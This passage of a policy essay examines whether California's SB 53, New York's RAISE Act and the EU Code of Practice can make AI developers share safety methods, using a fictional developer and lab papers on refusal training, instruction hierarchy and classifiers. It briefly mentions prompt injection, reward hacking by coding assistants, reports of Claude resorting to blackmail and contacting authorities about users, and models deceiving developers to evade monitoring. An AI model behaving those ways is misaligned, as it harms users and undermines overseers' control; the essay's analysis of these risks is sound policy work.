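# Can Disclosure Laws and Industry Bodies Get AI Companies to Share Safety Methods?

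## Safety methods that are also product advantages

A safety method is a technique that makes an AI system less likely to cause harm. It may be a training recipe, a filter on a model's inputs and outputs, or a procedure for testing a model before release. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, invent many of these methods and publish only some of them. A developer withholds a method when it keeps the method, or the details needed to reproduce it, from other developers.

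A safety method that one company keeps to itself protects only that company's users. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that sharing methods would spread good techniques faster, stop teams from repeating each other's work and raise the minimum standard across the industry. California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already address what developers must disclose, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives rival companies a channel for exchanging information. How much the disclosure rules or the forum can help depends on why a company would withhold a method.

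### One technique, two uses

A chatbot can answer a request it should have declined, or decline one that was harmless. A model that refuses every message mentioning a virus will give fewer harmful answers, but it will also refuse biology students. Better methods teach the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which reduces both harmful answers and needless refusals. Paying customers notice needless refusals, so these methods also improve the product. Businesses that build products on a model also want it to keep following their instructions when a user tries to talk it out of them, and some won't buy a model without safeguards.

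Three methods from developers' own papers show how close the two aims can lie. All the figures are the developers' own.

OpenAI used to train its models either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method that replaced this, which OpenAI used in GPT-5. During training, each answer receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *h* × *s*. A clearly dangerous answer gets no reward, however useful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it is unhelpful. The model therefore learns to give the permissible part of an answer or to suggest a safe alternative. The researchers compared two models that differed only in their safety training, asking human reviewers to judge their answers to requests about illicit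 behaviour. Reviewers rated 90% of answers safe under the new method and 87% under the old one. They found the new method's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old method's in 30%. These results show a stronger case for the method as a selling point than as a safety measure, though the share of clearly unsafe answers also fell by a third.

Another OpenAI method trains models to rank instructions by source. OpenAI's own come first, then those of the business that builds on the model, then the user's, then any text the model reads through a tool such as a web search. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, GPT-5-Mini, on tasks in which a lower-ranked message conflicts with a higher-ranked one. An attacker model kept writing new conflicting messages during training, and short computer programs graded the responses. When the trained model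 received a written safety policy, its unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7% with no loss of helpfulness on the same tests. Its score on an internal test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, rose from 0.44 to 1.00. This safety improvement is also a product advantage, because a company needs resistance to prompt injection before it lets an AI agent read its email.

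The gain came with some loss in ordinary chat, where the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 0.71 to 0.66. Its score on a test for needless refusals rose from 0.79 to 1.00, but that test resembled the training tasks. On a similar test adapted from academic work, the score barely changed (0.91 to 0.90).

The product advantage of better filters is mostly that they use less computing power and refuse fewer requests. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which block attempts to extract dangerous information about weapons, added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) concede in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that those burdens limited the system's use. Their new version screens every exchange with a detector that reads the model's internal activity and needs very little computing power, then passes only suspicious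 exchanges to a second detector that needs more. In a trial alongside the live service, it flagged 0.05% of traffic. It also used about a fortieth of the computing power of an intermediate design the team had built, and it withstood attacks better. In 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, no participant found a single technique that drew detailed answers to all the target questions.

Safety and commercial value overlap only partly. In the replies to *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post on why laboratories leave safety work unpublished, one reader argued that customers will pay for protection against everyday failures but have little reason to pay for lower odds of a global catastrophe, since that risk falls on everybody whichever vendor they pick. The post's author answered that the two are hard to separate, because a model that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks raises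 costs and is also a warning sign of something worse. Both points seem right. The commercial motive to withhold is probably strongest for methods that prevent ordinary failures, and it extends to methods that address catastrophic risks only where they also prevent ordinary failures.

### Why a laboratory would keep a method back

The plainest reason to keep a safety method secret is commercial advantage. The post's example is a technique that reliably reduces reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success without completing the task. A coding assistant that does this is both a hazard and a bad product, so a company that fixes the problem gains a selling point. The prospect of regulation can strengthen the motive. A laboratory that could already meet a stricter future standard would gain customers while its rivals caught up, so it has a reason to keep the method secret until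 the standard takes effect.

Trade secret law protects a safety method that gives a company a product advantage, provided the method has commercial value because it is secret and the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Publishing the method ends the protection. Rivals may also freely use the method if they work it out independently, so a company may want to keep even a partial description secret.

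A disclosure duty would directly address this reason, since each developer would give up its own secrets but receive everyone else's. But a footnote in the post raises the objection that laboratories might relabel safety research as capabilities research, or do less of it. The new label would be accurate for any technique that serves both purposes.

Security is a better reason than competitive advantage for withholding safety methods. Details of a filter help people get past it, and some safety findings would also help other developers build more powerful systems. The post's author accepts both as grounds for selective withholding. A disclosure duty cannot remove this reason and should not be designed to, but it can limit who receives the details, for instance by requiring companies to share them in confidence with a regulator or other laboratories.

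Sharing safety methods also risks embarrassment or a lawsuit. Anthropic published reports of its model, Claude, resorting to blackmail and contacting the authorities about its users. One reply to the post recalls that many news articles then vilified Claude, and its writer thought Anthropic had suffered for being the only company to publish such research. (Another reader thought the company had brought some of this on itself through its marketing.) Disclosing an expensive method can also embarrass a company that does not use it, because outsiders can ask why. A disclosure requirement that applied to every developer at once would remove much of the penalty for going first. It would reduce legal exposure less, because a written account of a known weakness can still be used in court even if a statute compelled the company to write it.

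Staff time is perhaps the most common reason safety research goes unpublished. The post's author suspects that most of it stays unpublished because publishing takes effort and much of the work is incremental. Small engineering improvements rarely look like a paper, even when they matter in total. A law can make companies spend time writing, but it can't so easily ensure that the result is useful to an engineer at another company.

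### The evidence of withholding

Enough insiders have spoken to establish that laboratories keep some safety research internal, but nobody seems to have measured how much. *On closed-door AI safety research* expresses confidence that this happens and much less about why, which is a fair reading of the accounts it collects.

Accounts from OpenAI seem to conflict on how much safety work the company publishes. In a July 2025 reflection on the company, Calvin French-Owen wrote of its safety work that "most of the work which is done isn't published", and that staff concentrated on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and prompt injection. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said that most of the research relevant to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparable) is published, though he acknowledged that he may be unusually good at ignoring pushback. Steven Adler, a former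 employee, met such pushback on several projects. If French-Owen and Gao are both right, the unpublished work is mostly practical, which is the kind that has commercial value.

Anthropic looks more open. One researcher told the post's author in late 2023 that the company had a policy of publishing safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. Another said more recently that researchers are largely free to publish and that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

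In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, so that competitors would not benefit from them (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers also said the company had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the field.

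Meta has also tightened its publication rules. Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* that FAIR, the company's fundamental research lab, now had to put its work through additional review before publication. Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known researcher, considered stepping down, partly over the new rules and partly over an unrelated appointment, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*.

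These reports are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the DeepMind coverage all goes back to one newspaper investigation. The new rules at both companies apply to AI research in general, and none of the reports identifies a particular safety method that stayed secret. An embargo also ends after six months, although that is a long time in this industry. Secrecy also hurts the laboratory, because researchers like to publish. Nolan cites figures from the data firm Zeki that put DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures in research and advanced engineering roles at about twelve to one in mid-2023 and about two to one in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, but staff also blamed rivals' pay and shares, so the rules can be only part of the cause.

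The motive is clearer in the self-driving car industry. The post cites an April 2025 study in which Sandhaus and colleagues asked people in that industry why companies are reluctant to share crash data. The interviewees regarded safety knowledge as private and as a competitive edge for their companies. Carmakers must demonstrate safety before they can deploy, so safety knowledge is more valuable to them than it yet is to a chatbot company. If AI law moves toward the same requirement, AI developers may come to see safety knowledge the same way.

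### How much a disclosure reveals

A company can publish something about a safety method and still withhold the most important details. Suppose a fictional developer, Firm A, has a model that gives harmful answers to 8% of the harmful requests in a test and needlessly refuses 6% of the harmless ones. A new training recipe cuts these figures to 1% and 2%. For a business customer that sends a million harmless requests a month, needless refusals would drop from 60,000 to 20,000. The recipe adds training on pairs of nearly identical requests, one harmful and one harmless, and uses a grading program to score each answer.

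| Disclosure level | What Firm A reveals | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. That a risk is addressed | "We train our model to avoid harmful answers." | Nothing it did not know |
| 2. Which kind of method | The model receives extra training on contrasting requests | Where to look, but not whether the search will pay |
| 3. How it works and performs | How the pairs and the grading work, and the fall from 8% to 1% and from 6% to 2% | That the result is attainable, and roughly by what route |
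| 4. Enough to reproduce it | The proportions of each kind of request, the grading rules, the training settings | How to rebuild the recipe with its own data and staff |
| 5. The code, data or model itself | The request pairs and the grading program | It can start training at once |

The step from level 3 to level 4 is larger than it looks. When Guo and colleagues left out one of their four groups of training tasks, the one in which refusing a harmless request counts as failure, the safety score rose slightly, from 0.957 to 0.974, but helpfulness fell from 0.773 to 0.613. A rival that knew only the general idea could easily leave out the same group, and its model would be safe but would frustrate customers.

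OpenAI released the tasks and grading code for this method, so disclosure at level 5 does happen without any law. Its paper on safe-completions is at about level 3. Yuan and colleagues give the reward formula and the training stages, but the safety scores depend on OpenAI's internal content policies, and a rival would have to write its own policies.

Whether a law or an industry body could get Firm A's recipe to a competitor comes down to four questions:

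1. **Must the information be produced?** Firm A may have a duty to describe its risks and none to describe its methods.
2. **Does it reach rivals?** A regulator could hold the whole recipe in a confidential file, and no other developer's model would be any safer for it.
3. **Is it detailed enough to use?** At level 2 a competitor still has nearly all the work to do, while level 4 spares it most of the experiments.
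4. **Does it survive claims of secrecy?** The proportions and grading rules are what a rival most needs, and they are also what Firm A would black out first as trade secrets.

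## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report some matters confidentially to the state. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies most of SB 53's text. Neither law requires a developer to reveal a safety method in enough detail for a competitor to use it.

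### Which companies and which risks

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework or summarise their risk assessments.

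The statute concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

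This definition leaves out most everyday failures. SB 53 doesn't cover a coding assistant that cheats on its tests, or a chatbot that refuses to help biology students, unless the same fault could lead to a catastrophe. The law therefore has little bearing on the methods that companies have the strongest commercial reason to withhold.

### What developers must disclose, and to whom

The main public document is the frontier AI framework, which a large developer must write, post on its website and comply with. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the mitigations it applies, its use of outside evaluators, and the security of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change,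 it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Competitors can read the framework, but their engineers would learn little from one that meets only the minimum requirements. A developer can meet the requirement to explain how it approaches "applying mitigations" at disclosure level 1 or 2, by naming the risk and perhaps the kind of safeguard. Another of the ten required subjects is how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". That may help to spread methods that are already public, because a company that ignores one has to publish an approach that leaves it out, but a method that one company keeps secret can't become industry consensus.

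The second public document is a transparency report, due when a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use, none of which concerns safety methods. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. These additions are level 2 with a little of level 3, since the results may show how well the safeguards performed. A system card that contains the required information counts as a transparency report. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these reports.

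A company that uses a model only internally does not have to publish a transparency report on it. Instead, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The Office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from California's public records law, so even a summary at level 3 would not help another laboratory.

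Frontier developers of any size must also report critical safety incidents to the Office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they result in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether internal use was involved, but it need not mention any safety method.

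Other developers could still learn from an account of what went wrong, but the statute gives them almost no chance to. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, after they "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets. The statute does not provide for passing reports to other developers. From January 2027 the Office must write an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, but it must anonymise and aggregate the information, which will probably remove most of the detail an engineer would want.

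SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. Reports can include as much technical detail as the danger requires. But withholding a good safety method doesn't violate SB 53, so these rules wouldn't protect an engineer who gave Firm A's recipe to a competitor or posted it online.

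Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers large developers that fail to publish or send a compliant document, make a prohibited false statement, fail to report an incident, or don't follow their own framework. Smaller frontier developers also have duties, but the clause sets no penalty for breaching them.

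### The redaction clause

A developer may redact its published documents where "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or where another law requires it. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

No official has to approve a redaction beforehand, and the developer does not have to send the full text to the state. The retention rule presumably exists to preserve that text for an investigation. The Attorney General can contest whether a redaction was "necessary". Embarrassment is not a permitted ground, so a company could not lawfully black out a poor test result just because it would look bad.

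### Firm A's recipe under SB 53

Suppose that Firm A, the fictional developer with the new training recipe, is a large frontier developer, and that some of the harmful requests in its test ask for help with biological weapons. (If none of them bore on a catastrophic risk, SB 53 would not reach the recipe at all.)

| What Firm A knows | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| It trains its models to refuse requests for weapons | A general account in the framework of how it applies mitigations |
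| The training uses contrasting pairs of requests | Probably nothing; "safety training" would be enough |
| The result of its weapons-risk assessment | A summary in the transparency report |
| Harmful answers fell from 8% to 1% | Nothing, unless the figures are part of that assessment, and then only a summary |
| Needless refusals fell from 6% to 2% | Nothing |
| The proportions, grading rules and training settings | Nothing |
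| The request pairs and the grading program | Nothing |

Firm A could satisfy the statute by mentioning safety training in one sentence of its framework and reporting in one paragraph of its system card that the released model's weapons risk was acceptable. A competitor would learn that Firm A takes the risk seriously, which the competitor probably already assumed.

Firm A would not need the redaction clause, because SB 53 doesn't require companies to disclose the recipe. Firm A could leave it out without explanation, whereas it would have to explain a redaction, and the explanation might alert competitors to something worth looking for. Deleting the trade-secret exception would therefore do little to spread safety methods.

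### Do penalties for false statements reward vagueness?

SB 53 bars every frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. One objection is that this punishes companies for being precise, because a company that claims more can get more wrong.

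The text partly supports this objection. Suppose Firm A promised in its framework never to release a model that answers more than 1% of the weapons requests in its test. If Firm A then released a model that answered 1.4%, the Attorney General could seek a penalty. If Firm A had instead promised "appropriate safeguards", the Attorney General would find it much harder to prove a violation.

The good-faith exception covers a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances, but it applies only to the ban on false and misleading statements, not to the penalty for failing to comply with a framework. A company is therefore fairly safe if it publishes a mistaken but reasonable figure in a system card, but it commits a violation if it breaks a numerical promise in its framework, even if it meant well.

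Vagueness doesn't fully protect a company, because a vague statement can still mislead. Firm A's would if it called its safeguards "effective" after its own tests had shown them to fail. The Attorney General can also penalise a large developer for failing to publish a compliant document, and a framework that only promises appropriate safeguards arguably doesn't describe the company's approach. The California Legislature told courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which would support that argument. But it is still easier to prove that a result of 1.4 exceeds a published limit of 1 than to prove that a document has too little detail.

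The penalties are also small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for larger companies. A developer that expects to miss a commitment can weaken it first, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Bad publicity is probably a larger deterrent, but it also falls hardest on companies that made clear promises.

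The objection is therefore fairly strong for promises about future conduct but much weaker for descriptions of safety methods. When Firm A describes its recipe, it reports what it has already done and knows whether the report is true. The main danger would come from putting the recipe in the framework, because the firm would then have to keep following it or publish a change whenever its engineers found something materially better. It could avoid this by describing the recipe in a system card instead. Fear of liability may explain why a framework has soft thresholds, but it isn't needed to explain a missing recipe, because SB 53 never required one.

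### Why California stopped at transparency

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but it failed. That bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, build in a way to shut it down, assess its risks and submit to third-party audits. It would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee compliance.

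Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), he acknowledged the urgency but wanted rules that were based on empirical evidence and could change with the technology. He then convened a group of experts, who in a June 2025 report recommended incident reporting, stronger whistleblower protection, and more transparency about risks and safeguards. The committee's staff describe SB 53 as a "narrower, transparency-focused approach" that puts some of those recommendations into law without dictating safety standards.

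According to the committee, SB 1047 would have controlled what developers did and had auditors check their work. When the bill failed, California probably lost a good deal of oversight but little sharing of methods, because an auditor can confirm that one company's method works without any other company learning it.

An earlier draft of SB 53, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), required a developer to describe "in specific detail" the procedures it used to test for catastrophic risk. That wording could have moved test procedures to level 3. The same draft required annual independent audits from 2030, with a high-level summary for the Attorney General. Legislators removed the audits first and then the demand for specific detail.

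Wiener's office told the Senate that developers would publish their protocols "in redacted form to protect intellectual property". The Secure AI Project, a sponsor of the bill, and its allies argued that the bill's duties on large companies were minimal compared with what those companies already did voluntarily. Keeping the requirements modest was a sensible way to get the bill past opposition from the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet, and the Assembly passed it by 45 votes to 7. But it also limited what the bill could achieve, because writing existing practice into law usefully stops companies from disclosing less than they do now without making them disclose what they were already withholding.

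The law was also intended for different readers from those a method-sharing law would need. The legislature's findings emphasise timely and accurate information for the government and the public. They mention competition only as one of several things that greater transparency can advance. In the law's first scheduled review, due by 1 January 2027 and repeated every year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but it is not required to do the same for the content of the disclosures.

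### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026. It closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), but the text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shows some differences.

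| Point | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million in revenue for a large developer | The same |
| Framework | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how the developer "handles" the same ten |
| Redactions | Five grounds, a notice, five years' retention | The same |
| Ban on misleading statements | Yes, with a good-faith exception | The same |
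| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of a determination or reasonable belief |
| Whistleblowers | Specific protections | No section on them |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
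| New disclosure duties by regulation | No general power | The state office may add them |

The words "in detail" matter most for safety methods, because they give New York's Attorney General a stronger argument against an empty framework than California's has. Firm A might have to name its safety training and explain how it decides that the training has worked, which would bring its framework to level 2 and perhaps partly to level 3. It could still redact the proportions and grading rules as trade secrets, but it would have to acknowledge the redactions. If developers write one framework for both states, as seems likely, Californians will also benefit from New York's wording.

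The first version of the RAISE Act went further. It required a developer to describe its testing procedures in detail and to state its compliance requirements specifically enough that others could readily determine whether it had met them (Mondaq, *New York's RAISE Act*). This would have directly addressed the vagueness problem. Developers would also have had to show the unredacted protocol to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division and pay for an annual independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Giving officials access would not have given competitors the method, but it would have let someone outside the company check whether its redactions were justified. The final act keeps the phrase "in detail" but drops the other requirements.

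New York has more freedom than California to share confidential reports with other government bodies. Its office may send them incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk, and it may take trade secrets into account but doesn't have to. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange such reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. That would help regulators compare companies, but it wouldn't help companies learn from each other unless a regulator passed on the lessons in general form. New York's annual report, due from 2028, could be one way to do that, because it can include anything the office considers relevant to frontier model safety, as long as it doesn't compromise trade secrets, security or public safety.

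The most promising provision is the office's power to make rules. The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements wherever these would facilitate safety and transparency. The act's examples include "post-critical safety incident information, sharing plans and protocols". Because of the comma, this could mean plans for sharing information after an incident or sharing plans more generally. On either reading, the office could try to require fuller descriptions of safety methods without a new statute. The redaction clause applies to documents that developers publish under the act's transparency section, so the office would have to specify in any such rule what companies could redact. A company would very likely challenge a rule that required it to disclose its safety methods in detail.

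So far the state's work has been mostly administrative. The office, called DIGIT and part of the Department of Financial Services, opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Large developers must register by 1 January. Under the department's guidance, summaries of internal-use risk are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

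New York has also opened a research centre at Binghamton University to test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which may limit the plan's effectiveness. Its scientists could still help smaller developers by working out, from the outside, which safeguards are effective.

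In late October 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced RAISE Act 2.0, a bill to expand the law. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), it would extend the law to frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years, even if they have not released a product. These developers would have to report quarterly on how much of their AI research is automated, and state-licensed examiners would evaluate their safety practices. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* adds that a senior officer would have to certify the company's filings, and that the maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat would apply to each day of a violation. Thirty days of a repeat violation could then cost $90 million. That is enough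 to make a company take the duty to describe its safeguards "in detail" more seriously, but it would also make the company more careful about every precise promise in its framework. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act could make the question moot by displacing state rules.

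## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The EU requires much more technical detail about safety methods than California or New York, but nearly all of it goes to a regulator. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets the binding duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives companies one way to meet them. Under the Code, companies describe every safeguard on a covered model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, but other developers see at most a summary.

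### Binding duties and a voluntary Code

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission, the Act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold, which is under review, is a tenth of the American one. The Commission also says that providers of these models must notify it, assess and mitigate the risks, run evaluations, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. None of these duties requires a provider to share safety methods with other developers.

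The Code turns these broad duties into specific steps. Independent experts wrote it in three chapters, and the one on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. The Commission has confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and it promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. But the safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

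The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list.

A provider that didn't sign has the same duties under the Act. It can show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta would have to persuade the AI Office that its own assessments and safeguards are good enough, without an agreed checklist. It probably wouldn't have to publish a summary, because that commitment comes from the Code and is not among the duties the Commission lists. Rivals would lose little information, since the summaries don't have to contain much.

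### What the AI Office receives

Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it manages systemic risk across its models, and a Model Report on each model it releases. Signatories submit both to the AI Office through EU SEND, a platform that the European Commission says ensures confidentiality.

The Framework is the less revealing of the two, at disclosure level 2. It must define tiers of risk, give a "high-level description" of the safeguards the company would need at each tier, and estimate when the company's models will reach the next tier. The AI Office gets unredacted access within five business days of the company approving the document.

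The Model Report is much more detailed. It must include:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with an account of the tasks and the scoring;
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- a comparison of the risks with the safeguards in place and with the model's full capabilities drawn out;
- a description of all safety mitigations, how they hold up against attack, and their limitations;
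- a high-level account of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including new safeguards.

The company must supply the report by the time it puts the model on the market, and it may redact only what national security law requires. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. California receives no comparable document.

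Such a description reaches level 3 because it covers how a safeguard works and how well it performs. The AI Office can then request "a detailed description of the safety mitigations implemented", which the company must keep for at least ten years after the model's release. Samwald and colleagues don't define "detailed". A demanding official could read it to include training proportions and grading rules, which would be level 4, while a company would probably argue that a few pages of explanation were enough. The chapter has no general requirement to hand over the code or data behind a safeguard.

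The requirements for test procedures go further. Evaluations must be reproducible, and a company can show this by securely releasing adequate amounts of test data and code to the AI Office, which would be level 5. But it can also have an independent third party repeat the evaluation, so it doesn't have to give officials the test itself.

Incident reports are also more detailed than California's "short and plain statement". For an unintended release of model weights, the company must file an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved. A final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, must include a root-cause analysis that covers the inputs used and any safeguards that failed. Another developer could learn a lot from this report, but under the chapter it goes only to the AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities.

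### What the public receives

Measure 10.2 of the chapter requires signatories to publish "a summarised version of their Framework and Model Report(s)", but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may leave out details that would weaken their safeguards if made public, and may cut material "to protect sensitive commercial information". The published Model Report must include "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment results and the safeguards.

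The measure doesn't require Firm A to publish its safety recipe. Even where publication is necessary to mitigate systemic risk, the company has to publish only a summary, and it can remove anything commercially sensitive. Read alone, the opening condition could support a broader duty. If every developer would make safer models after learning the recipe, publishing it might seem "necessary" to mitigate systemic risk, and the drafters tell readers to interpret the chapter in light of that aim.

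"Sensitive commercial information" is also a looser category than California's "trade secrets". A failed experiment or a supplier's name might qualify without meeting the legal test for a trade secret. Unlike SB 53, Measure 10.2 does not require the company to mark or explain what it removes. A signatory covered by SB 53 must still follow California's rules in the documents it publishes there, so the EU measure will often add little to what competitors can already read.

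### Confidentiality under Article 78

Article 78 of the AI Act protects the trade secrets that companies give to regulators, and the Code applies this protection to everything signatories send to the AI Office. But Margoni and King (2026) point out in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* that Article 78 is subject to the exceptions in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which permits disclosure where EU law requires or allows it and for certain legitimate interests.

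Margoni and King rely partly on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a case about individuals' right of access under EU data protection law. The Court of Justice held that a company can't defeat an access request merely by asserting trade secrecy, and that an authority has to weigh the interests case by case. Margoni and King want the same procedure under the AI Act. The provider would have to prove that its information is secret, and an authority would decide how much to disclose and would record its reasons.

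This argument is strong for the people Margoni and King mainly have in mind, such as authors who want to know whether a company trained on their books. It is much weaker for a competitor that wants a better training recipe, because secrecy doesn't prevent the competitor from exercising any comparable right. The definition of a trade secret also works against the competitor. Margoni and King observe that it fits "structured, bounded know-how" better than huge collections of training data from public sources, and a recipe is that kind of know-how.

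Their procedure would be more useful for policing public summaries. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists trade secrecy claims among the difficulties of enforcing the Act, and a company can easily call something sensitive when it is only embarrassing. The AI Office has the full Model Report to compare with the published version, whereas California's Attorney General would first have to obtain the unredacted text.

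### Firm A's recipe under the Code

Suppose Firm A signs the Code and uses its recipe in a model with systemic risk. Its test again includes requests for help with biological weapons, one of four areas of risk that every signatory must assess. (The others are loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.)

| What Firm A knows | What the AI Office receives | What rivals can read |
|---|---|---|
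| It trains its models to refuse requests for weapons | A description in the Model Report | A high-level description |
| The training uses contrasting pairs of requests | Probably in the same description | Nothing, if Firm A removes it as commercially sensitive |
| Harmful answers fell from 8% to 1% | The 1%, with the scoring method and samples; probably the 8% too | A general account of the result, perhaps without figures |
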